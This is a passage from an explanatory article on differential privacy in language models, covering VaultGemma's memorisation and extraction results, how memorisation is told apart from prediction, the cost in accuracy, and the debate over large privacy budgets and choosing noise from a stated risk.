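| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's exact rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2's to 13.6%. VaultGemma reproduced about 30% less than the two models closest to it, but it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from DP. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of data but is larger, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size but was trained on different data.

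These results are consistent with the guarantee, which is weak or absent for text that appears in many sequences. Some of the matches may not have come from memory, because a good model can sometimes predict text it has never seen.

### Separating memory from prediction

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose a test for memorisation in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. The tester collects passages that resemble the training text but were not in it, such as Wikipedia articles written after the model's training ended, and measures how likely the model is to produce the correct continuation of each. A training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher on this measure than nearly all the unseen passages. With 999 unseen passages and a false alarm rate of 1%, for example, its score must be higher than the tenth-highest among them.

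The baseline can be large for short passages. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, correctly produced the next 10 tokens of about 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable unseen passages, so about 24% of the apparent extractions are false alarms. But for 50 tokens from a book, the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because the model was extremely unlikely to produce the right continuation of a book outside its training data.

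Diwan and colleagues used 50-token continuations but didn't compare them with unseen text, so some of the 7.6% may be standard wording that the model could predict. That is much harder to argue for one of their examples, in which VaultGemma was given half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 digits and letters, and completed it correctly. A blind guess at the other 20 characters would succeed about once in 10²⁴ attempts.

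They also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common names. In 2 of 200 attempts, the output contained information that matched a real person. They say this isn't calibrated evidence of memorisation, since they couldn't check whether those details were in the training data.

### The cost in capability

DP made VaultGemma much less capable than an ordinary model of its size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1, compared with 61.0 for Gemma 3 1B and 47.9 for the much older GPT-2. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2, Gemma 3 1B 39.8 and GPT-2 6.0. Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

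*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong than every version of Gemma in the comparison that was trained without DP. In one test, on Wikipedia science articles that didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles.

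This loss is closely related to the protection, because DP limits how much the model can learn from any one sequence, whether it contains a patient's insurance number or the only good description of a rare disease. A fact that appears in thousands of documents can still greatly affect the model.

### The dispute over large budgets

Because strong guarantees reduce accuracy so much, some researchers argue for much larger budgets. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues summarise several relevant studies. Ziller and others found in 2024 that large budgets can protect medical images against reconstruction while keeping models more accurate. In the same year, Aerni and others found that budgets well above 1,000 can protect against membership attacks better than some defences with no formal guarantee. In 2025, Cyffers argued that data holders shouldn't reject large budgets and then turn to methods with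 no certified protection.

Noise with an ε above 1,000 could still be useful because ε describes the worst case. An ordinary record may affect the finished model so little that even this small amount of noise hides most of its influence.

A proof also shows that large budgets can protect long, unpredictable records. A budget of ε = 1,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to ρ ≈ 807. If an image consists of 12,288 independent Gaussian numbers, any attacker's normalised error at that budget is at least 0.88, so the image remains almost entirely hidden. This fits the transition at ρ ≈ d. But if all the images are combinations of the same 100 patterns, the minimum error drops to about one in ten million. Whether ε = 1,000 is safe therefore depends on how predictable the data are.

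Critics object that a large ε gives no useful guarantee about membership or easily guessed secrets. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the budget and how precisely one calculates the risk. At ε = 10, Bayes' rule limits an attacker guessing a yes/no secret with equally likely answers to 99.995% accuracy. If the mechanism adds Gaussian noise and has this ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, the full error curve lowers the limit to 84%, which is weak protection but not worthless. At ε = 100, the limit from the full curve is above 99.9999%.

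The evidence from failed attacks is also open to challenge. Swanberg and colleagues note that attacks have failed against DP-SGD with values of ε from 100 to a billion, but a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a model reveals. Someone may find a better attack later, and the hospital can't recall a model that other people have already downloaded. In the image experiments, for example, the 2023 attack succeeded at budgets where the 2022 attack had failed, though the newer attack also had access to the gradients.

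The case for large budgets is strong when the only serious harm would be the recovery of a long, unpredictable record that appears once in the data. Medical scans may come close to this if the attacker has no list of candidates. The case is much weaker for a patient's file, which may contain a detailed scan, a yes-or-no diagnosis, and a name that an attacker could guess from context.

### Setting the noise from a stated risk

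A data holder can choose how much noise to add without starting from a conventional value of ε. It first decides what attackers might want, estimates how often they would succeed without the release, and sets a limit on how often they may succeed with it. It then uses the least noise that keeps 1 − f(baseline) within that limit.

Kulynych and colleagues' bound calculates risk more precisely than earlier methods, so a data holder can add about 20% less noise at the same stated risk. The lower noise is why their sentence classifier became so much more accurate.

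A hospital can reduce the noise much further by protecting against fewer of an attacker's possible goals, but this exposes patients to more risk. Suppose it adds Gaussian noise and wants to keep any attacker's advantage below 15 percentage points, whatever the attacker is looking for. The noise then needs a standard deviation of about 2.6 times the sensitivity, which gives ε ≈ 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the hospital protects only random nine-digit insurance numbers and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery, a standard deviation of 0.34 times the sensitivity is enough, and ε is about 16.

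This is almost eight times less noise, and it protects the insurance numbers as intended. But if half the patients are diabetic, an attacker could correctly tell whether a patient has diabetes up to 93% of the time, compared with 57.5% under the stricter rule. Swanberg and colleagues warn data holders not to treat limits on particular attacks as a general reason to weaken privacy protection.
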